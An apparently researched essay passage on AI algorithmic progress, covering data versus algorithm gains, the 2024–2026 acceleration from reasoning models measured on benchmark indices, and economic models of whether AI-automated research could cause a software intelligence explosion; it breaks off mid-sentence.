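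A contest with a fixed target encourages tricks that work only for that target. Jordan, who founded the contest, acknowledges that some of the methods are unlikely to work at larger scales. In October 2024 he applied the current recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times larger than the contest's. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense and cost $233 to train. An earlier reproduction had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. By then, training the contest's small model was about 3.5 times as fast as at the start. Most of the gain carried over to the larger model, but some was lost after a single increase in scale, and the leading models are far larger still. Gundlach also saw slightly larger gains in smaller models and found no speedrun technique whose value clearly grows with scale, as the transformer's does.

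### New algorithms or better data

Most studies of algorithmic progress attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute cannot explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of this remainder comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which developers chose and often generated to teach the skills that tests measure, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. AI companies also buy such data written by experts, and the two largest suppliers each earned around $1 billion a year.

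Byrnes took the argument further. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimated that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have raised training efficiency at most 10-fold, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes the rest of the apparent progress to other sources:

- Growing scale keeps increasing the measured value of the transformer, as Gundlach and colleagues found.
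- Engineers fit training more closely to the hardware. Each such effort has a ceiling, and the job starts again whenever the hardware changes.
- Developers use better data, including the outputs of larger models.

He also thinks some estimates from inside the industry count the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60 percent of capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40 percent because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get back to 60 percent, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms as well as the full increase in compute, although only the compute has grown.

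As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a 2026 program that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He suggested how the 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (fitting the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

These factors are guesses that he chose to be consistent with the total, so they show that his account is possible and no more.

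A commenter replied in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* that large training runs between 2019 and 2025 reached 30 to 55 percent of their chips' capacity, so better use of hardware can explain a factor of two at most. The commenter also listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that Muon alone gave about a 2-fold gain. Byrnes revised his essay in response, raising his estimate for learning methods from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

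Gundlach and colleagues found that combining improvements yields much less than the product of their separate gains, so the list of untested techniques is weaker evidence than it looks. But their experiments only cover methods up to 2023, and Byrnes had to guess at everything since. He also writes that he has no experience in training language models.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran an experiment close to one that Millidge had proposed a year earlier to settle part of the dispute. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while replacing the recipe was equivalent to 3.7 times the compute. Changing both was equivalent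 to about 15 times the compute, or a gain of 1.57 times a year. Although this is less than the two separate gains multiplied together, Patel and Han found that the effects of text and recipe were mostly independent, since adding one effect for each explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores.

For small models, then, Millidge and Byrnes were right that data mattered more. It is less clear that this holds for the largest models. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, about a thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues took as typical for 2023. They note that a small model benefits greatly from carefully selected text because it has little capacity, while a large one can absorb text of mixed quality. Many changes to the training recipe are also meant to keep very large runs stable, which has no value in a small experiment.

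The result also depends on the test. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, and data selected to teach school subjects improves that less than it improves answers to questions about those subjects. Gundlach adds that GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text about ten times, which is wasteful. He estimates that better text accounted for only a 2- to 4-fold gain over the period, and that training once on the right amount of text accounts for much of the rest. Including both effects raises his yearly rate for the speedrun's scale from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold.

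Byrnes suggests that if the learning method improved at most 10-fold in the eight years after the transformer, researchers may generally get close to the best version of a new technique quickly, leaving little to improve. Muon is evidence against this. It came seven years after the transformer, replaced a standard component that thousands of people had used, and may have saved half the compute. If researchers had already been close to the best version, an improvement that large would probably not have remained to be found.

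The dispute also bears on how long the gains can last. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages. There are only so many ways to choose better pages from it, so selection is a finite stock in the sense of the apple-picking model. Text written by AI systems could provide a new stock, but Patel and Han did not test it. They have no particular reason to think that data gains are about to end, but if the gains did end, pretraining would lose what has been its largest source of efficiency at the scale they studied.

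## Reasoning models as a test, 2024 to 2026

Most studies of algorithmic progress cover pretraining, but since late 2024 much of the improvement in the best models has come from another stage of training, reinforcement learning. In this stage a model attempts many difficult problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI used it to train o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely used reasoning models, which it released in September 2024. The models learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI points out that training them did not take much more compute than OpenAI's earlier models had needed.

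The episode is a good test of the three views because it has a clear starting date, several people made forecasts before the results came in, and there are now two years of results.

### What people predicted

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Other commentators said that AI as a whole was hitting a wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that there was no wall.

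People who had studied reasoning models closely expected a burst of progress. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected much better results as companies raised their reinforcement-learning budgets. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI had reached a "crossover point", at which a powerful new method was still cheap enough to improve quickly.

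Later in 2025, Epoch AI worked out when this might end. OpenAI had trained o3 only four months after o1 with ten times as much compute, and that compute almost certainly went into reasoning training. The total compute used in the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year, so reasoning training could grow faster than that only until it made up a large share of the total.

R1's reinforcement-learning stage took an estimated 6 × 10^23 operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10^26, or about 170 times as many. If reasoning compute grew tenfold every four months and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, reasoning compute would catch up in about eleven months. Its growth would then drop from a thousandfold a year to fourfold. In charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek, each tenfold increase in compute appeared to add about the same amount to test scores, so the yearly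 gain from added reasoning compute would shrink by about four-fifths.

Epoch AI warned that progress might also stall earlier, because developers could run out of suitable problems to train on. But progress might continue after compute growth slowed if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, was more pessimistic about training. He estimated from OpenAI's published results that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. A 10,000-fold increase takes sixteen months at the early pace of o1 and o3, but more than six years if compute grows fourfold a year. Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

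In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast posted online, made a similar prediction about the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It estimated that this length had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months, and it outlined a possible return to the older seven-month pace by the end of 2026, when reinforcement learning would use a sizable share of all compute.

### Putting many tests on one scale

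A single test is a poor guide to a two-year record, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests and 179 models into one scale with the formula

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The score is 88 percent when α · (C − D) is 2 and 12 percent when it is −2. Two models that never took the same test can be compared as long as other models link the tests they did take.

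The formula simplifies capability to a single number. For instance, it predicted too high a score on a coding test for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method and adds new results as they come in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. The table tracks the best score in Epoch AI's data, which run to 1 September 2026.

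| From | To | Time | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | 15 months | 3.8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | 3 months | 6.6 | 29 |
| o1-mini | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 11 months | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 10 months | 12.5 | 15 |

The first row helps explain why some people thought AI had hit a wall. The best models had improved by less than four points in fifteen months, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction. Models without reasoning then improved faster. GPT-4.5, the last of these to hold the record, scored 137.6 in February 2025, 7.6 points above the best model of June 2024. The people who saw a wall were wrong about AI as a whole, and their case that pretraining had hit one was weak too.

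Epoch AI fitted a line to each group and found that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models gained 14. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points higher in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. The breakthrough therefore brought a jump and faster progress afterwards.

The faster pace has not faded so far. In the first section's example of the law of idea production, effort doubled every year, and a technology that started at twice its long-run pace slowed to 1.3 times that pace in its second year. If the index had followed that pattern, growth would have fallen from about 15 points a year to about 8, but it stayed at 15. One explanation may be that the example assumed a β of 1, since a burst would fade much more slowly with a β as low as that of computer chips. Another is that new gains replaced the first ones as they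 ran out.

No model beat Claude Fable 5 in the last twelve weeks of Epoch AI's data. That is little evidence of a slowdown, since the index also went about fourteen weeks without a new record in late 2024 and fifteen in early 2025.

### When the acceleration began

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could reveal an acceleration soon after it started. They created artificial records in which the speed of progress doubled at a known date, fitted a line with one bend to each, and raised an alarm if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. With realistic noise, the method detected the change within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38 percent of the records in which nothing had changed.

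In the real data, the method put the bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the threshold for an alarm. Epoch AI later found that progress on its index sped up by 90 percent that same month, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

An acceleration in April 2024 is odd if reasoning models caused it, because o1-preview didn't come out until September. The method may explain the gap. A line with one bend can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the level that reasoning models reached that month. Extended backwards, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models meets the line for other models in about February 2024. A sudden jump in September could therefore look like an acceleration that began in the spring. But non-reasoning models also improved quickly from mid-2024, so some of the acceleration may have had other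 causes.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which allowed for a jump, fitted eight kinds of curve to part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall across the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. On these measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

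The results are good evidence that progress accelerated. They don't test whether the acceleration would last, because none of the eight curves compared can speed up and later slow down again.

### Longer tasks and harder mathematics

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that models can complete, also grew faster. In a January revision, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over its whole record since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023. These rates equal about 3.6-fold and sevenfold growth a year. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4.9 hours in November 2025, a little over twice GPT-5's horizon three months earlier. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for the Claude figure.

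The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include people's failed attempts and the uncertainty about how long tasks take them. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

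The largest rise was on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31 percent, up from the previous record of 19 percent. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 97.6 percent, according to results reproduced by Vellum.

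The formula above suggests that progress was steadier than the sudden jump in these scores makes it look. Taking the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer undoes the S-curve and gives α · (C − D), which should rise evenly if capability does.

| Model release | Score | Log-odds | Rise per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | 5% | −2.9 | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 31% | −0.8 | 0.4 |
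| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 87.8% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 | 0.6 |

The rise per month changed little. The figures are rough, because Epoch AI revised the problems during this period and one more or one fewer solved problem matters a lot near 100 percent. Still, when a test's problems are similar in difficulty, scores will rise slowly, then steeply, then flatten out even if capability grows at a constant rate. The record rules out a plateau in mathematics over these fourteen months, but it is consistent with either a burst or a steady trend. This tier can't measure what happens next, because scores have almost no room left to rise.

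### More spending

The spending explanation is hard to separate from the easy-gains explanation because, early on, the two partly overlapped. Companies had spent so little on reinforcement learning that a tenfold increase was cheap, and those increases were the easy gains. The two explanations differ on what should have happened once budgets were no longer small.

Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs by about the first half of 2026, and that progress would then slow. It correctly predicted a fast start, but the index shows no slowdown up to June. Companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell whether reasoning training took longer than expected to catch up or whether progress continued after it did.

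In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect a plateau. They fitted S-shaped curves to the results of experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). If those curves hold, adding compute to the same training recipe eventually stops helping, and developers need a better recipe or a stronger starting model to improve further.

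Longer reasoning is another form of spending. It can raise a model's score without better training, but users pay for the extra computation every time. Epoch AI lists greater use of compute when answering, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning itself as changes that arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated using its index. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell steeply, whereas it should have stayed high if spending on answers had produced most of the gains.

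A large training run can also lift one model above the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that a jump in performance on long software tasks in early 2026 was a single data point and might reflect an unsustainable increase in training compute.

### Tests that companies train for

Developers may have aimed their training at the skills the tests measure. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and the measures that accelerated are concentrated in those two fields. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

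Ho and colleagues found that scores on their capability index explain 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The two measures may agree because both track general ability or because both track the same checkable skills, so they support each other less than they seem to.

Some of the scores OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra did not carry over well to other versions or measurements of the same tests. OpenAI announced 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The same article reports that OpenAI gave a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, while the test's operators measured 63 percent.

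METR has tried to measure work that is harder to check, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its evaluations in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

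*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, horizons estimated from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart.

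The comparison is too harsh. Employees probably give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon even if ability were rising quickly. Some requests may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain entirely by these effects, and it suggests the burst has been much larger on well-defined tasks than in ordinary work.

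Training for tests cannot explain all of the gains, least of all those in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems, whose answers no company could have trained on. The gains in mathematics are real, even if they are concentrated where answers can be checked.

### Help from AI itself

AI systems that speed up research could also keep a burst going. They could not have caused the original acceleration, since the models of 2024 could do little research by themselves, but they are a better explanation for 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's recent progress with its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes the result as about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9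 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

The baseline for this estimate runs from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so the doubling would be a second acceleration.

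The public record neither confirms nor excludes a second acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose at the same rate before and after GPT-5, released in August 2025. But dividing the record at GPT-5 Pro, released two months later with almost the same score, gives growth of 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after, 1.4 times as fast. METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The Epoch result is too fragile to settle the matter because it changes when the dividing date moves by two months.

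### What 2027 could show

Progress after o1 has been faster than the earlier trend, which meets the first half of the definition of a burst. The second half requires the pace to fall back. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90 percent range of 166 to 176 for a new record holder released that day. If progress had returned to the old pace of 6 points a year after Claude Fable 5, the best score would be about 166 by then, at the bottom of the range. The two paths would be clearly separate by the end of 2027, when the best score would be about 184 at the reasoning pace and about 172 at the old pace, a difference as large as the gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

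If time horizons returned to the old trend, they would grow about 3.6-fold during 2027 instead of sevenfold. METR's new, longer tasks matter for measuring this because its previous set was too short to track that growth reliably.

If a burst is nearing its end, progress should also slow unevenly. It should slow in mathematics and programming, where companies began reinforcement learning first, before it slows in fields where the method arrived later. Gains should depend increasingly on longer and costlier reasoning, as Ord expects, so scores at a fixed cost per task would rise more slowly than the best scores. The slowdown should happen while companies are still increasing their spending and staff.

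If the change of trend were lasting, the index would keep rising by about 14 points a year after the compute used for reinforcement learning stopped growing faster than total compute, and the gains would spread to work that computers can't check, such as choosing research directions. If the models' own research sustained that pace, the reasoning breakthrough would have mattered mainly by making such research possible. A new breakthrough in 2027 could hide the end of the reasoning burst.

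No single release can decide between these patterns. Ho and colleagues designed their method to detect accelerations, and even for those it produced many false alarms. Reasoning models have set a new record on the index about every eight weeks, so 2027 should bring roughly seven more. Several consecutive records below the range would be much stronger evidence of a fading burst than one disappointing model.

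## Returns to AI research, and what changes when AI does it

METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI assistance is already speeding up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures that also suggest this. In those figures, AI systems' share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

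Whether this help brings a passing burst or something longer depends largely on r, the returns to research effort.

### Estimating r for software

When efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Ho and colleagues estimate that language models became 2.7 times as efficient each year, which is 99 percent a year with continuous compounding. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, or 85 percent. Dividing 99 by 85 gives an r of about 1.2. This is rough, because the efficiency data end in 2023 and the staff data start only in late 2022.

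The most reliable estimate comes from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers record how much each change raises the program's rating, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

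Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) and SAT solvers, which check whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. For each field it had only an average growth rate and a count of the people who had published. The central estimates all exceed 1, but each rests on a single data point, so there is no way to check whether the law of idea production fits.

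Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), lists these figures alongside Davidson's earlier ones for hardware. The table also includes Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models and three figures for other parts of the economy.

| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 7 | |
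| AI chips, 2006–2022 | 5 | |
| Transistor density | 5 | 4.6–7.3 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| US economy as a whole | 0.25–0.32 | |
| Corn yields, broad measure of effort | 0.2 | |

AI software thus falls between chips and crops. Forethought thinks most of these figures are too low for AI because they leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, and new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. It suggests that including each of these could up to double the figures, and its best guess for r, before considering hardware, is 1 to 4. The doublings are judgments, so little data supports the upper end of that range.

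While people do the research, nothing special happens at r = 1. A field with an r of 0.9 and one with an r of 1.1 both progress steadily if effort grows steadily, and both slow down if it doesn't. If r is 1.2 and staff growth at AI companies falls from 2.3-fold a year to 1.2-fold, efficiency growth would eventually drop from 2.7-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. That would look like a plateau, although ideas would not be running out any faster than before.

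### When AI supplies the effort

The threshold appears when better AI means more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort E is proportional to A. The law of idea production becomes

growth of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1), and slows down if r is below 1.

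Forethought illustrates this with an example in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI needs two months. The same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of AIs only doubles.

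If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and their total never exceeds eight months. Tripling the papers each time corresponds to an r of about 0.6, and multiplying them by 1.5 corresponds to about 1.7.

No real technology can improve without limit in eight months, so r must fall below 1 at some point. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching effective limits. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year from all sources, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. If so, an r above 1 leads to a very large burst and then a plateau at limits set by physics and mathematics.

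Even if r is below 1, automation could produce a burst of progress by suddenly increasing research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. That would equal the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The plausible range is 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models.

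Forethought guesses that such a workforce would cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months, roughly the gain that better software, better chips and higher spending together now deliver in a year, and progress would keep slowing. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

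Forethought's guess also implies a lot of duplicated work. If effort rises a thousandfold and progress only sixfold, λ is about 0.26 over that range. Forethought's examples of later doublings don't account for duplication.

Duplication affects how fast progress accelerates even when it doesn't change r. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

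But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers working at once make 2.6 times as many discoveries, whereas duplicated work would make the increase less than double. With the same r, reaching the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and more than three and a half years if λ is 0.5. The estimates of r are also uncertain. Of the three 90 percent intervals that Ho and Whitfill give, only the one for language models lies wholly above 1.

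### Compute grew at the same time

All these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra chips, which would bias r upward. Chan and colleagues make this point and give the example of the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. With the number of chips fixed, the real r would be lower than the historical estimate.

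In Davidson's account, each increase in hardware let researchers look for methods that work only at the new scale, where improvements were easy to find because nobody had looked before. With fixed hardware, researchers would get no new easy improvements of this kind. Two estimates from computer vision suggest how large the effect could be. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured it at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. If effort grew at the same rate in both cases, the slower figure would cut the r for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.8.

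Forethought therefore lowered its range from 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2. The threshold is near the middle of the new range, so Forethought's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" depends on judgments about which workarounds would succeed.

More compute also helped because researchers need it to run experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If it is near 0, the inputs must be used in nearly fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity for compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

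The result depends on what counts as compute. Counting all research compute gives an elasticity of 2.58, so many AI researchers could make up for fixed hardware. Counting how many experiments a company can afford at the scale of its largest models gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would soon lack the compute to test their ideas. The second calculation is right if useful experiments must grow along with the leading models. In that case, more efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because companies would use them to train larger models and the experiments would have to grow again.

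Small differences in the elasticity have large effects. One common formula is

research output = (½ · compute^ρ + ½ · researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is negative when each input is hard to replace. If compute stays fixed and the number of researchers becomes unlimited, output rises by a factor of (½)^(1/ρ). With a ρ of −0.2, which is an elasticity of about 0.83, the factor is 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise gives a limit of about 30 for this ρ. With a ρ of −1, which is an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 2. In either case, automation would bring a burst with a ceiling on its speed, and progress would then slow as improvements became harder to find.

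Forethought gives several reasons why compute might limit research less than this. Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop failing ones sooner. Some improvements, such as better prompts, need little compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable changes were the ones whose advantage grew with scale, so their value may be hard to see in small experiments.

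Training takes time too, and the largest runs can last three months or more. Forethought argues that companies could shorten them as efficiency improves. A thirtyfold gain could cut each run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for training a larger model. If so, training time would delay an acceleration without preventing it.

### Agents that pick the low apples

Calculations based on r treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough AI agents can always do the work of a good researcher. Cunningham and Shetty drop this assumption in their apple-picking model, where agents can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left is

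remaining = h·exp(−a·x − b·y) + (1−h)·exp(−a·x)

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and a and b are the rates at which people and agents find apples. People can pick any apple, but agents can pick only the low ones, which make up a share h of the total.

Suppose h is 0.4, a is 0.1 and b is 1, so agents find low apples ten times as fast as people for the same money.

| Units spent | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agents only |
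|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 82% | 65% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 60% |

Agents do far better than humans at first, but humans catch up at about five units of work, and the agents then make no more progress. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's ability by the point at which humans catch up. Two runs of an agent that matches five units of human work do not equal ten units of human work.

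A company that wants the most apples for its money should therefore start with agents and switch to people. The best time to switch is when another unit of agent spending yields no more than another unit of human spending, which happens when

y = (1/b) · ln(h(b − a) / ((1 − h)a))

With these numbers, y is ln 6, or about 1.8 units. By then a third of the apples are gone, which would have taken people alone about four units. People then pick the rest at the same rate as before, about a tenth of what remains per unit. The agent has moved progress forward once but has not made later progress any faster.

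In this example, if a new generation of agents raises the reach from 0.4 to 0.6, it can clear another third of what remains before it makes sense to switch back to people. If it raises the reach only to 0.5, it can clear a sixth. These proportions don't depend on how much work people did between the two generations. AI-assisted research would therefore consist of many small bursts, each followed by a return to the human pace.

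Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smooth anyway, because companies release new agents often, human discoveries open up more work for agents, and AI helps people with their part of the research. This resembles the overlapping stocks of the steady-trend view, with new agents opening the stocks. The trend would hold only as long as agents' reach kept growing by enough from one generation to the next.

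Their evidence, from April 2026, shows agents improving software that experts had already worked on, mostly through modest changes. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in training its Gemini models 23 percent faster. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 percent faster. In the nanoGPT speedrun, two improvements from AI systems each made training about 1 percent faster.

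Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could then add between a week and a month of professional work to a well-optimized program. GPT-6 Astra's later results in mathematics show that the reach of AI systems has grown, which is consistent with the apple-picking model. That model would be wrong if a single generation of agents kept finding improvements at a steady rate as it ran for longer.

Agents can also become self-improving in this model. Cunningham and Shetty let the next agent's reach depend on how many apples people and agents have already picked:

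next reach = c × (apples picked − minimum needed)

Suppose that raising an agent's reach by one point gives it access to 0.8 points' worth of new improvements, and that each point's worth raises the next agent's reach by 1.5 points. Each point of reach then adds 1.2 points in the next generation, and progress speeds up without human help. If improvements are scarcer at higher levels of difficulty, so that another point of reach gives access to only 0.6 points' worth, the 1.2 falls to 0.9 and the process dies out. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating, depending on how many improvements there are at each level of difficulty.

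Nobody has measured this for AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect relatively few easy improvements in pretraining, because it takes a large, slow experiment to tell whether a change works at scale. They expect more in areas where agents can test ideas quickly and with little compute, such as prompting and the software around a model. The earliest gains from agents may therefore come in these areas and be a poor guide to progress in the rest of AI development.

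### Tadepalli's two conditions

The apple-picking model assumes that a company can run as many agents as it likes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes limits on both what AI can do and how much of it a fixed number of chips can run. Tadepalli criticizes the standard law for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

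Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Research needs all its tasks, so plenty of one kind of work can't fully make up for a lack of another. He concludes that progress would accelerate without growth in compute or human researchers only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

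If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but people still have to do the others, and their work holds everything up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the AI workforce is spread thinner and doesn't grow. Tadepalli measures each part by its returns to research effort and finds that both must exceed 1:

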